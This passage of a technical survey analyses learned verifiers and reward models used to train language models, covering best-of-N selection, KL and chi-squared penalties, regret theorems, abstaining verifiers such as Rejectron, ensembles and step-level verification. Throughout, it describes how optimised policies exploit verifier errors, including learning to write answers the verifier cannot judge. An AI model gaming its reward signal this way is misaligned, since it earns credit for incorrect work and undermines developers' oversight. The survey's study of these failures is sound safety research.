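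Selection also makes false acceptances matter more than false rejections. The system rarely returns an answer that the verifier wrongly rejected, because another answer scores higher. But it may return a wrongly accepted answer instead of a correct one, especially on hard problems, where there may be few correct answers to choose from. If the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts writes a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. The verifier could have an error rate of 0.1% on this problem and still be nearly useless for finding a solution.

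Errors need not have the very highest scores for the same thing to happen. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups of scores follow bell curves, with correct answers having the higher mean m and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation s. With few samples the means decide the contest, and with many samples the spreads do. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

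N = exp((m_correct − m_incorrect)² / (2(s_incorrect − s_correct)²)).

With means one point apart and standard deviations 0.3 apart, the formula gives about 260 samples. It is an approximation for large N and doesn't give the exact best number of samples. Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance, so the conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common.

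The possible gain from more samples grows slowly by comparison. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) models answers as Gaussian vectors whose true quality is a linear function of their coordinates. Even with a perfect selector, the expected gain from N samples is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations of quality, which is 3.0 for 100 samples and 4.3 for 10,000.

### When a KL penalty does limit the damage

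Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known best policy. If r(x) is the verifier's score and β is the strength of the penalty, this policy is

Q(x) proportional to P(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

taking P to be the reference model. A small β lets the policy concentrate on high scores.

If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so false acceptances keep their share of the accepted answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of the starting model's answers, and 1% of all the model's answers are false acceptances. Under the ideal policy, false acceptances then make up at most 2.5% of answers, however small β is. Actual training adjusts a network from a few samples per question and need not preserve these proportions. The 2.5% limit also doesn't hold for graded scores, because the ideal policy then raises the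 probability of the highest-scoring errors more than that of other errors.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy's density ratio to P is at most exp(1/β), so its error rate is at most exp(1/β) times the error rate under P. To guarantee that a 2% error rate under P rises to at most 6%, β must be at least about 0.91, and the policy can then at most triple the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one. At β = 0.1 the cap on the ratio is about 22,000, so the bound on the policy's error rate is below 100% only if the error rate under P is below one in 22,000.

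### Low test error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves general results about reward models, which include learned verifiers. It measures a policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper calls a training distribution safe, for a given ε and L, if every reward model with average error of at most ε under that distribution leads only to policies with regret below L. This definition expresses error as a fraction of the true reward's range and assumes that the policy maximises the learned reward perfectly.

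A sufficiently low error is enough if P gives positive probability to every possible input and output. The proof gives a threshold,

ε < k × p_min × L / √2,

where p_min is the smallest probability that P gives to anything, and k is a factor of at most 1 that depends on the task. If the rarest output has probability one in ten million and the developer will tolerate a regret of 10%, the average error must be below about seven in a billion. The threshold is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it much.

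For a fixed ε, a reward model can have average error below ε and still allow high regret. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and P assigns its outputs a total probability below ε. A reward model could give those outputs the top score and score everything else correctly. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would maximise the model's score. A verifier, for example, could accept every miscounted tile argument while judging all algebra correctly.

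Collecting training data from a different distribution may not help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no outputs, every possible training distribution is unsafe, because no distribution can give substantial probability to every policy's outputs. With ε = 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, so some style will always be rare in the training data.

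Fluri and colleagues extend both the positive and negative results to policies trained with a penalty. A low enough error still guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy if P gives everything positive probability, the penalty is continuous and smallest at the reference policy, and the reference policy doesn't already maximize the true reward minus the penalty. But a training distribution is unsafe if it gives low enough probability to the outputs of some deterministic worst-case policy, where how low depends on the task and the strength of the penalty. They prove a separate version of this negative result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from pairwise comparisons of the reference model's answers and the policy is trained with a KL penalty. This version applies if every prompt has some answer that is both bad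 enough and rare enough under the reference model.

The negative results for penalised policies rely on reward models that can give rare outputs scores high enough to outweigh the penalty. Yano and colleagues cite a related 2024 argument by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that a KL penalty can't fix heavy-tailed reward errors. Verifier scores between 0 and 1 are less able to outweigh the penalty, as the exp(1/β) cap shows, but that cap is still large when β is small.

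These are worst-case results, like the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model exists, however unlikely training is to produce it.

### Coverage and the cost of best-of-N

The largest density ratio may depend on a single strange text. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) uses an average instead. Its coverage coefficient C is the target policy's density ratio to the starting model, averaged over the target policy's own answers. A large C means poor coverage. If the starting model is correct 5% of the time, and the target policy writes only those correct answers in the same relative proportions, each answer has a density ratio of 20, so C is 20.

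The analysis covers any method that samples answers from the starting model and returns one, with access to their probabilities and scores. Here P is the starting model, and the verifier's mean squared error on that model's answers is ε². If both the verifier's scores and the true scores are always 0 or 1, ε² is the error rate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the verifier's average error on another policy's answers by √(C × ε²), where C is that policy's coefficient. This bound can be much smaller than the one from the largest ratio.

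No method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than this. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a verifier with mean squared error ε² for which the method falls short of some target policy by at least ¼√(C × ε²). With C = 20 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.11 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

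For best-of-N, their upper bound on the shortfall is roughly C/N + √(N × ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as N grows because the sample is more likely to include good answers. The second term rises because the sample is also more likely to include answers that the verifier overrates. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be as large as about ε^(2/3), while the best method achieves about ε when C is moderate. If ε is 0.01, these shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01.

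Best-of-N does much better when the largest density ratio is no greater than the average one. This is true in the example with C = 20, where every correct answer has the same ratio, and generally in tasks where answers are simply right or wrong and the target policy keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then performs nearly as well as the best possible method. Choosing N requires knowing roughly how accurate the verifier is and how hard the problem is for the starting model.

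### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism, the principle of discounting high scores that have little evidence behind them. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1 and so penalises large ratios much more heavily. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's probability by (r(x) − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ is chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier therefore grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as it does under the KL penalty.

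Suppose 1% of answers are errors with a score of 1, and the other 99% are correct answers with a score of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the policy writes errors 60% of the time under the KL penalty and 6% of the time under the chi-squared penalty. Raising β to 0.3 would lower the KL-penalised policy's error rate to 5%, so the example doesn't show that KL penalties must fail. But Huang and colleagues cite a proof that in some cases no choice of β gives the KL-penalised policy the best achievable guarantee, whereas their method matches the lower bound up to a constant. Their method's guarantee also doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows. To get the best result, the developer must still set β from C and ε, which may be unknown.

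In these tests, pessimism helped most with weak reward models. On grade-school mathematics with the small model Phi-3-Mini and a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison favored the pessimistic method by tuning β but not N, yet the method still showed no clear advantage with good reward models.

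Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-N looks poor partly because of how Huang and colleagues measure success. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often an answer beats one from the starting model, and they judge the reward model by how often it ranks two typical answers wrongly. By these measures, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its performance still declines when N is too large, so they propose drawing N samples and choosing at random among the N/M with the highest scores. This keeps the density ratio at about M or below, however large N becomes. If 1% of answers are errors with the highest scores and M is 20, this method returns an error about 20% of the time, while the error rate of best-of-N approaches 100% as N grows.

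Other work applies the same idea during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that the chi-squared divergence limits how much accuracy a reward model loses on a new policy, and builds a training method on this result. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a chi-squared penalty on how often a policy visits each situation provably improves true reward, and in tests the results depended less on the penalty's strength than they did with a KL penalty. A developer can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with a pessimistic one.

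Penalties on the density ratio restrict rare answers whether they are right or wrong. If a method caps the ratio at 20, a valid tile argument with probability one in ten million under P can't exceed one in 500,000 under Q. The developer gets a guarantee about the policy by preventing it from adopting the new strategy.

### Training the verifier for the policy it will produce

A developer can try to make the verifier accurate on the outputs the policy is moving toward, instead of constraining the policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) analyses this approach in a simplified setting. Inputs are high-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the true reward is a polynomial of the input's position along one hidden direction, with an upper limit. The labels contain bounded noise. The reward model is a two-layer network, and the policy is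 the optimal one under a KL penalty.

Low average error is not enough even when outputs are rare in the training data rather than absent, because the policy gives exponential weight to high rewards. A one-dimensional example illustrates this, although its reward is unbounded, which the assumptions exclude. Suppose outputs in the training distribution P follow a standard bell curve, the reward equals the output, and β is 0.25. The ideal policy is then a bell curve centred on 4, so half of its outputs lie above 4, compared with only about three in 100,000 under P.

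Higuchi and colleagues therefore give training examples with high rewards exponentially more weight. The first layer learns the hidden direction, and the second then learns how reward varies along it. They prove that a constant fraction of the neurons learn the direction, provided the weighting during the first layer's training stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. This is encouraging for unfamiliar answers, because a network that has learned what the reward depends on can use common examples to learn about rare ones.

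The second stage is harder. The bound on lost reward includes an error term: the network's prediction error multiplied by a measure of how well the weighted training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. Lowering β brings the policy closer to a demanding target but increases this error term. In a typical case where the weights come from true labels, halving β multiplies one part of the term, the approximation error, by about 3.4, before counting any loss of coverage. If the weights come from an imperfect reward model, as they often would in practice, and the learned features span ten dimensions, the corresponding factor in the general bound is 64. The developer must therefore stop lowering β while the error term is still acceptable. The analysis also excludes extreme inputs along the learned directions, and nobody knows whether the quality of a written solution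 depends on anything as simple as one direction.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers a developer should label before optimising. They assume training reaches the ideal policy under a KL penalty, and bound that policy's shortfall by the product of half the optimisation pressure (1/β), the variance of the corrected judge's error on the labelled distribution, and the largest density ratio of any policy that might result to that distribution. The last factor is a reason to draw the labelled outputs from the "envelope", a distribution that gives each output a probability proportional to the highest it could have under any policy optimised for a reward close to the current judge. Both the true reward and the corrected judge must be that close to the current judge, which the developer typically can't check.

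One test used trivia questions where a user insists on a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge was a language model prompted to reward agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and ideal optimisation against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because almost all of those answers were correct. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took more than 14,000 draws from the starting model, but only about 450 from the envelope.

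The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because each label corrected the judge only on that exact answer, whereas a verifier usually generalises from one example to similar ones. The method also needs the probabilities of a policy already optimised against the flawed judge. Developers can use it to decide where to look for errors once that policy exists, but it can't provide a guarantee before then.

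## Guarantees that survive when a verifier may abstain

The coin-toss argument doesn't apply to a verifier that may abstain, because such a verifier can avoid errors on the tile arguments by declining to judge them. But a verifier that abstains on everything makes no errors either, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often the verifier abstains. That limit can't apply to every kind of answer.

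*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) limits abstention on answers from P. It defines PQ learning, in which the learner receives labelled answers from P and unlabelled answers from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a verifier that misjudges at most a fraction ε of answers from Q and abstains on at most a fraction ε of answers from P. P and Q can be any two distributions, even ones with no overlap, but the definition assumes that one true labelling applies to both and belongs to a known class C.

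The unlabelled answers are essential. Research on selective classifiers, which may abstain, goes back to the 1950s, but most of these classifiers use only the training data to decide where to abstain, so anyone who finds a single confident mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this by filling half a test set of handwritten letters with near-copies of letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network that can abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on this test. Under a natural shift from lower-case to mixed-case letters, its error rate was only 0.81%. A policy trained against a verifier is more like the near-copy test, since the policy learns to repeat whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

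### How Rejectron chooses where to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for verdicts that the labelled answers do not settle:

1. Train a verifier h on the labelled answers.
2. Search C for a candidate c that agrees with h on every labelled answer and disagrees with it on as many unlabelled answers as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled sample, abstain from now on wherever they differ, and repeat step 2 on the answers that remain.
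4. Otherwise stop, and use h to judge everything that remains.

Step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. With n labelled and n unlabelled answers, the dataset contains n + 1 copies of each labelled answer with h's verdict, and one copy of each remaining unlabelled answer with the opposite of h's verdict. Contradicting h on one labelled answer therefore adds more training errors than a candidate could avoid across the entire unlabelled sample.

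The proof that errors are rare assumes that the true labelling f is in C. Since h makes no mistakes on the labelled answers, f agrees with it there. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the remaining sample, f would disagree with h enough to be a candidate, so the search could not have stopped. Abstentions on P are rare because Rejectron never abstains on a labelled answer, and new answers from P resemble the labelled ones. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

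Suppose a policy partway through training writes 70% algebra and 30% tile arguments, and half of the tile arguments miscount the corner tiles. P contains only algebra. Let C consist of three labellings that agree on all algebra. On tile arguments, h accepts everything, f accepts only the correct counts, and g accepts only the miscounts. Suppose training returns h, and ε is 2%. The search might first find f, which disagrees with h on the miscounts, or 15% of the sample. It then finds g, which disagrees with h on the correct counts, another 15%. After these two rounds, the verifier abstains on all tile arguments and judges only algebra.

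If the developer can rule out g in advance, the second search finds nothing. The verifier abstains on the miscounts but accepts the proper counts, and the guarantee covers these verdicts even though no labelled answer used tiles. Which answers the verifier may judge therefore depends on C. A narrow class allows more verdicts but may leave out the true labelling, in which case the proof fails. A class as rich as a large neural network probably contains a labelling close to f, but it also contains g and many other ways to label tile arguments.

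A rich class also needs a great deal of data. If v is the VC dimension of C, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron abstains on at most a fraction ε\* of answers from P and misjudges at most 2ε\* of answers from Q, where

ε\* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With v = 10, δ = 1% and the 750,000 solutions in Cobbe and colleagues' recipe, the limits are 3.9% and 7.8%. With a VC dimension of one million, reducing ε\* to 5% would take about 83 billion labelled answers. A better algorithm wouldn't help much in general, because for some classes the sum of the two rates must be at least of order √(v/n). Halving that sum then takes four times as many labels, compared with roughly twice as many when P and Q are the same.

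### Why few abstentions on Q cannot be promised

When g is in the class, any verifier that judged the tile arguments would face the coin toss again. A low error rate on Q therefore requires abstaining on most of them, however common they are. The limit on P ensures only that the verifier remains useful for familiar answers. It carries over to Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap:

abstentions under Q ≤ abstentions under P + TV(P, Q).

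TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of answers. Here it is 30%, so a verifier that abstains on 2% of answers from P abstains on at most 32% of answers from Q. Density ratios give a slightly tighter bound. If the algebraic answers keep their relative proportions, each has a ratio of 0.7, so abstentions on algebra make up at most 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% of Q. Even if the verifier abstains on all of the other 30%, the total is at most 31.4%.

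In return, the developer can promise an error rate of at most 2% on Q. If the verifier always had to answer, the developer could promise no less than 16.4%, with 15% from the tile arguments and 1.4% from algebra. But the 2% is a share of all the policy's answers, including those on which the verifier abstains. The verifier judges 68.6% of the answers, so its error rate among those could be as high as 2/68.6, or 2.9%. If it judged only 5% of answers, up to 40% of its verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

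The bound on abstentions weakens as the overlap shrinks. For the policy in the earlier table, whose answers are 70% code and tile arguments, it rises to 72%. With no overlap it reaches 100%, so the verifier may abstain on everything. The bound can also be far higher than the actual abstention rate. A policy that changes only its phrasing may rarely write the same text as before, which puts TV close to 1, but Rejectron abstains only if some candidate treats the new phrasing differently.

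### Computation, noise and batch-level tests

Finding the best candidate in step 2 is computationally hard even for simple classes, because the artificial labels may not match any candidate perfectly. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduce this difficulty with an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice. It first divides answers into those the trained verifier accepts and those it judges incorrect. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a classifier to flag answers from Q but almost none from P, and it abstains on every flagged answer.

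They also prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard, up to polynomial factors, as learning from labels with noise on one side only. PQ learning is easy for some classes but probably hard for conjunctions, which accept an answer if it meets every condition on an unknown checklist. Conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also learn rules that accept an answer if it satisfies at least one of several checklists. The question of whether such rules can be learned efficiently dates from 1984 and was still open in May 2026.

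Noise weakens the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best labelling in C errs on a fraction η of answers under both P and Q, no learner can guarantee to keep both its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%. The limit matters for verifiers trained on final answers, since some of their labels are wrong.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the learner refuse an entire distribution instead of individual answers. It must accept if inputs have the same distribution under Q as under P, and whenever it accepts, its error on Q must be low. In their main test, the learner compares averages of products of features in the two samples and refuses if any differ noticeably. This is fast for several standard classes when P is Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform. *Learning Neural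 Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers with neural networks. However, if 30% of a policy's outputs are tile arguments, a refusal would also leave the developer without verdicts on algebra.

The early tests could refuse because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by removing outliers. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose squared values are much larger on average under Q than under P, discards the points where it is largest, and repeats. Little of P is lost because these regions contain far more of Q than of P. The resulting batch-level tests tolerate moderate shifts. When P is Gaussian or uniform, the same method also gave PQ learners for linear classifiers and several other classes, the first whose running time does not grow exponentially with the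 number of features. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning much faster for several classes by also using the trained classifier's predictions to decide what to discard.

Without such assumptions about P, refusing whole batches is no easier than abstaining answer by answer. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves this by converting any learner that refuses whole batches into one that abstains on individual answers. It also shows that linear classifiers become efficiently learnable for any P and Q if the learner can choose which points to have labelled before it sees Q. Written solutions are neither Gaussian nor uniform, so the fast algorithms don't directly apply to them, although a developer might choose features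 of the solutions whose distribution is closer to one of these.

In *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Goel, Pei and Wang extend this approach to sequences of decisions, where a learner imitates an expert, such as a driver, in an environment that has changed. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy consistent with the expert's demonstrations and stops as soon as a small set of other consistent policies disagrees with it. For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with task length if costs are sparse and the policy class stays the same size. But the learner also needs unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment, and after a large shift it may stop in nearly every episode.

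### What abstention costs the policy

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, so the developer must decide what reward to give an abstention. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a question. The verifier accepts 4 algebraic answers, judges 8 answers incorrect and abstains on 4 tile arguments, which are valid and use a new strategy. If the reward for an abstention is 0, the group-based algorithm gives the tile arguments an advantage of about −0.6, the same as the incorrect answers, and training makes them rarer. If the developer leaves them out of the group instead, training doesn't reinforce them, while the accepted algebra becomes more probable.

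If an abstention earns as much as an acceptance, a miscounted tile argument on which the verifier abstains earns the same reward as a valid one. The policy can then earn the maximum reward by writing only answers that the verifier cannot judge. The error rate on judged answers may stay low, but it no longer limits how many incorrect answers earn a reward.

A smaller reward has the same problem on hard questions. If each abstention in the example earns 0.5, the accepted answers get an A of about +1.5, the tile arguments +0.3 and the incorrect answers −0.9. Training reinforces an abstention whenever it earns more than the group's average, which is most likely when familiar methods rarely work. A new strategy would also be most valuable on these questions, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the strategy is valid.

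*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), where OOD means "out of distribution", assigns a fixed loss to each abstention. Its bound on the total loss adds this fixed loss multiplied by the total variation distance. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention 0.1, a distance of 30% adds 0.03. This may be acceptable when a system is only answering users' questions. During training, however, the developer also loses the strategies that the policy would have developed, and the bound does not include that loss.

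The remaining option is to send abstentions to a person. If each training step produces 8,000 answers and 30% are tile arguments, that person would have to review about 2,400 answers per step. It would take less work to label a sample of tile arguments and add them to the verifier's training data, so that P includes geometry. By the earlier formula for a million candidate verifiers, one of them perfect, about 920 labels would be enough for a 2% error rate on tile arguments. The developer would then need new labels for each new strategy instead of each answer. Labeling answers that the verifier has accepted is also useful, because it can reveal false acceptances.

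The abstention rule also goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the policy later starts writing Python. Rejectron chose its candidates because they disagreed with h about tile arguments, but they may agree with h about every program. The verifier would then judge the programs without abstaining, and the guarantee wouldn't cover its verdicts. The developer has to collect new unlabelled answers from the changed policy and run the search again.

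The old labels remain usable, though. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a second version of their guarantee for a fixed batch of test answers. It holds for all possible batches at once, even if an adversary who knows h and the labelled data writes them. A developer could therefore generate a batch and run Rejectron on it before assigning rewards. But the theory requires each batch to contain roughly as many unlabelled answers as there are labelled ones, and with ε = 5%, each batch could require training up to 20 candidate verifiers.

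### Abstaining when several verifiers disagree

A common approach that needs less compute is to train several verifiers once, on the same labelled answers but with different random seeds, and abstain when their verdicts differ. This can catch unfamiliar answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy is optimised against them.

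However, agreement among verifiers does not guarantee that their verdict is correct. The coin-toss argument applies to an ensemble's unanimous verdicts as well as to a single verifier's. Five verifiers may all learn to favour length and accept the same long, miscounted tile argument. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of miscounted arguments. If their mistakes are independent, all five accept only one in 100,000, but if they all rely on length, all five accept the same 10%, and training makes those arguments more common. A stricter rule would accept only what every hypothesis consistent with the labels accepts, but five trained networks are a tiny sample of those hypotheses.

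Language models used as judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Agreement among better verifiers may therefore be less informative about the errors that remain.

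Optimising a policy against an ensemble exposes these shared errors. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles did better than single reward models, especially if their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Policies still exploited the ensembles to some extent because all members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined score of several evaluators first improved at grade-school mathematics, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the ensemble's score kept rising.

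These experiments combined scores and did not test abstention, but an abstention rule based on disagreement also lets through any error that all members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that such an error changes the average score without creating disagreement. Looking inside the models doesn't remove the problem, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that shared errors can be internally consistent, leaving no contradiction to detect. A larger ensemble doesn't remove it either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the optimised policy's true reward approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best according to the biased average.

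Unlike an ordinary ensemble, Rejectron searches for disagreement. Goel, Pei and Wang tested how much this matters with a simulated walking robot whose motors had lost 60% of their torque. An expert took over from the learner when validators, the policies used to check the learner, disagreed with it. Validators trained to disagree on unlabelled data from the new environment recovered 51% of the performance gap between the learner and the expert, compared with 16% for validators trained as near-copies of the learner. In one version of the Atari game Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, and the near-copies never disagreed. Choosing the best validators from a pool mattered less. In four of the five main environments, a simple vote of the whole pool did about as well as the algorithm's selection.

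A flexible neural network trained to disagree with h may be able to match it on all the labelled answers and contradict it almost anywhere else, including on new answers from P. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call the lack of control over this overfitting the most significant obstacle to using Rejectron in practice. Their method, the Detectron, trains one ensemble to disagree with the original classifier on answers from Q and another to disagree with it on unseen answers from P. If disagreement is clearly easier to produce on Q, the method reports a harmful shift. It outperformed earlier tests on image and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten examples from Q. A developer could use it to decide when to stop trusting a verifier, but it doesn't bound the verifier's error rate.

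## Theorems on verifiers that must judge any chain of reasoning

The verifiers discussed so far judge an answer as a whole. But a mathematical solution is usually a trace in which each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and a verifier can check the steps one at a time. Balcan and colleagues (2025) prove that such a verifier can learn to reject every faulty trace for nearly every problem, including traces unlike any in its training data. The coin-toss argument seems to rule out this kind of guarantee, so the assumptions behind the proof matter.

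The verifier reads a problem and the beginning of a trace, and decides whether the latest step is valid, given that the earlier ones are. To judge a whole trace, it checks each step in order, given the ones before it. It accepts the trace if it accepts every step, and otherwise reports the first step it rejected. H is again the class of candidate verifiers, and the main theorems assume that one of them is perfect.

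### Three goals for a learned verifier

The easiest goal, simple verification, is accuracy on traces from the training distribution P. The learner gets random traces from P, each marked with its first faulty step if it has one. These labels take more work than those of Cobbe and colleagues, which needed only the final number. A finite class H requires the (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) traces given earlier. An infinite class of VC dimension v requires on the order of (1/ε)(v log T + log(1/δ)), where T is the largest number of steps in a trace, so longer traces add little to the sample size. The guarantee covers only traces from P, so it no longer holds once the policy changes how it writes.

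Balcan and colleagues call the stronger goals trustable verification. Here the problems still come from a fixed distribution, but the traces can come from anywhere. A trusted source, which they call a gold-standard reasoner, supplies correct solutions for training. The amount of training data needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. The table assumes a million candidate verifiers, ε = 2% and δ = 1%.

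| Goal | Training data | Guarantee | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verification | Random traces, marked with the first faulty step | Correct verdict on 98% of traces from P | About 920 traces |
| Trustable verification, few correct solutions | Problems with all their correct solutions | For 98% of problems, accepts every listed solution and nothing else | About 920 problems |
| Trustable verification, many correct solutions | Problems with one random correct solution each | Accepts no faulty trace, and for 98% of problems accepts at least 90% of correct ones | About 350 million solutions |

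### Negative examples from every first deviation

Suppose the school problem has one correct solution, in three steps, and every step must come from a list of 1,000 possible steps. There are then a billion three-step traces, and all but one are faulty. Every faulty trace matches the correct solution until its first wrong step, and there are only 999 possible wrong steps at each of the three positions. The learner therefore needs only 2,997 negative examples rather than a billion labels. It makes each one by copying the correct solution up to some point and then adding one wrong step. A verifier that accepts the correct solution and rejects these 2,997 beginnings will reject every faulty trace.

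If a problem has several correct solutions, they form a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge. The learner adds a negative example for every step that leaves the tree.

The proof resembles the one for simple verification, with problems in place of traces. Call a candidate bad if it fails on at least a fraction ε of problems. A candidate fails on a problem if it rejects a correct solution or accepts some faulty trace, and if it accepts a faulty trace, it must also accept that trace's first deviation. Either mistake shows up in the training data if the problem is in the sample. A bad candidate therefore makes no mistake on m sampled problems with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and summing this bound over all candidates gives the formula.

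For the problems on which the verifier succeeds, no amount of search by a policy will find a faulty trace that passes. But the verifier counts a solution as correct only if it is on the list. If the trusted source solves the school problem only by algebra, the learner labels the first step of the tile argument as an error, and the verifier learns to reject a valid solution.

The list could hardly be complete in ordinary English, since replacing "so" with "hence" makes a different trace. The assumption fits better when solutions have a fixed form, as in Balcan and colleagues' example of a program that solves logic problems and always chooses its next case by the same rule.

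They also show that when each problem has one correct solution and the list of possible steps is short, this kind of verifier can be used to solve the problems. Anyone can try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for the second step, and so on, which takes at most 3,000 queries in the example. Learning the verifier is therefore about as hard as learning to solve the problems. This no longer holds if the verifier only has to reject faulty traces by the time they are complete. For a logic puzzle with exactly one solution, checking a finished solution is quick, but there is probably no fast general method for finding it.

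### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

When a problem has many correct solutions, the trusted source can't list them all. The learner gets one random correct solution per problem and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every candidate in H that accepts all the training solutions, and it accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is always one of the remaining candidates, so the algorithm never accepts a faulty trace, even on problems that the problem distribution would never produce.

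Soundness alone is cheap, because a verifier that rejects everything is also sound. The training data are needed to limit false rejections. To accept at least a fraction 1 − η of correct solutions on all but a fraction ε of problems, the algorithm needs at most

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

training solutions. These correct solutions must come from the same source as the training solutions, so nothing limits false rejections of a new kind of solution.

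The required sample size grows with |H| instead of its logarithm, and for some classes no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the traces fall into 1,000 equal groups. Each candidate rejects one group and accepts the other 999, and only one group is actually faulty. A correct training solution eliminates only the candidate that rejects its group, so after 250 solutions at least 750 candidates remain. A verifier that accepts half of all correct traces must accept some from at least 250 groups that did not appear in training, and the faulty group is among them with probability at least 1/3.

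A single faulty example would have settled the matter. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar contrast in another theoretical setting, where a detector of false statements typically can't succeed if it learns only from true statements but can if it also learns from statements labelled as false.

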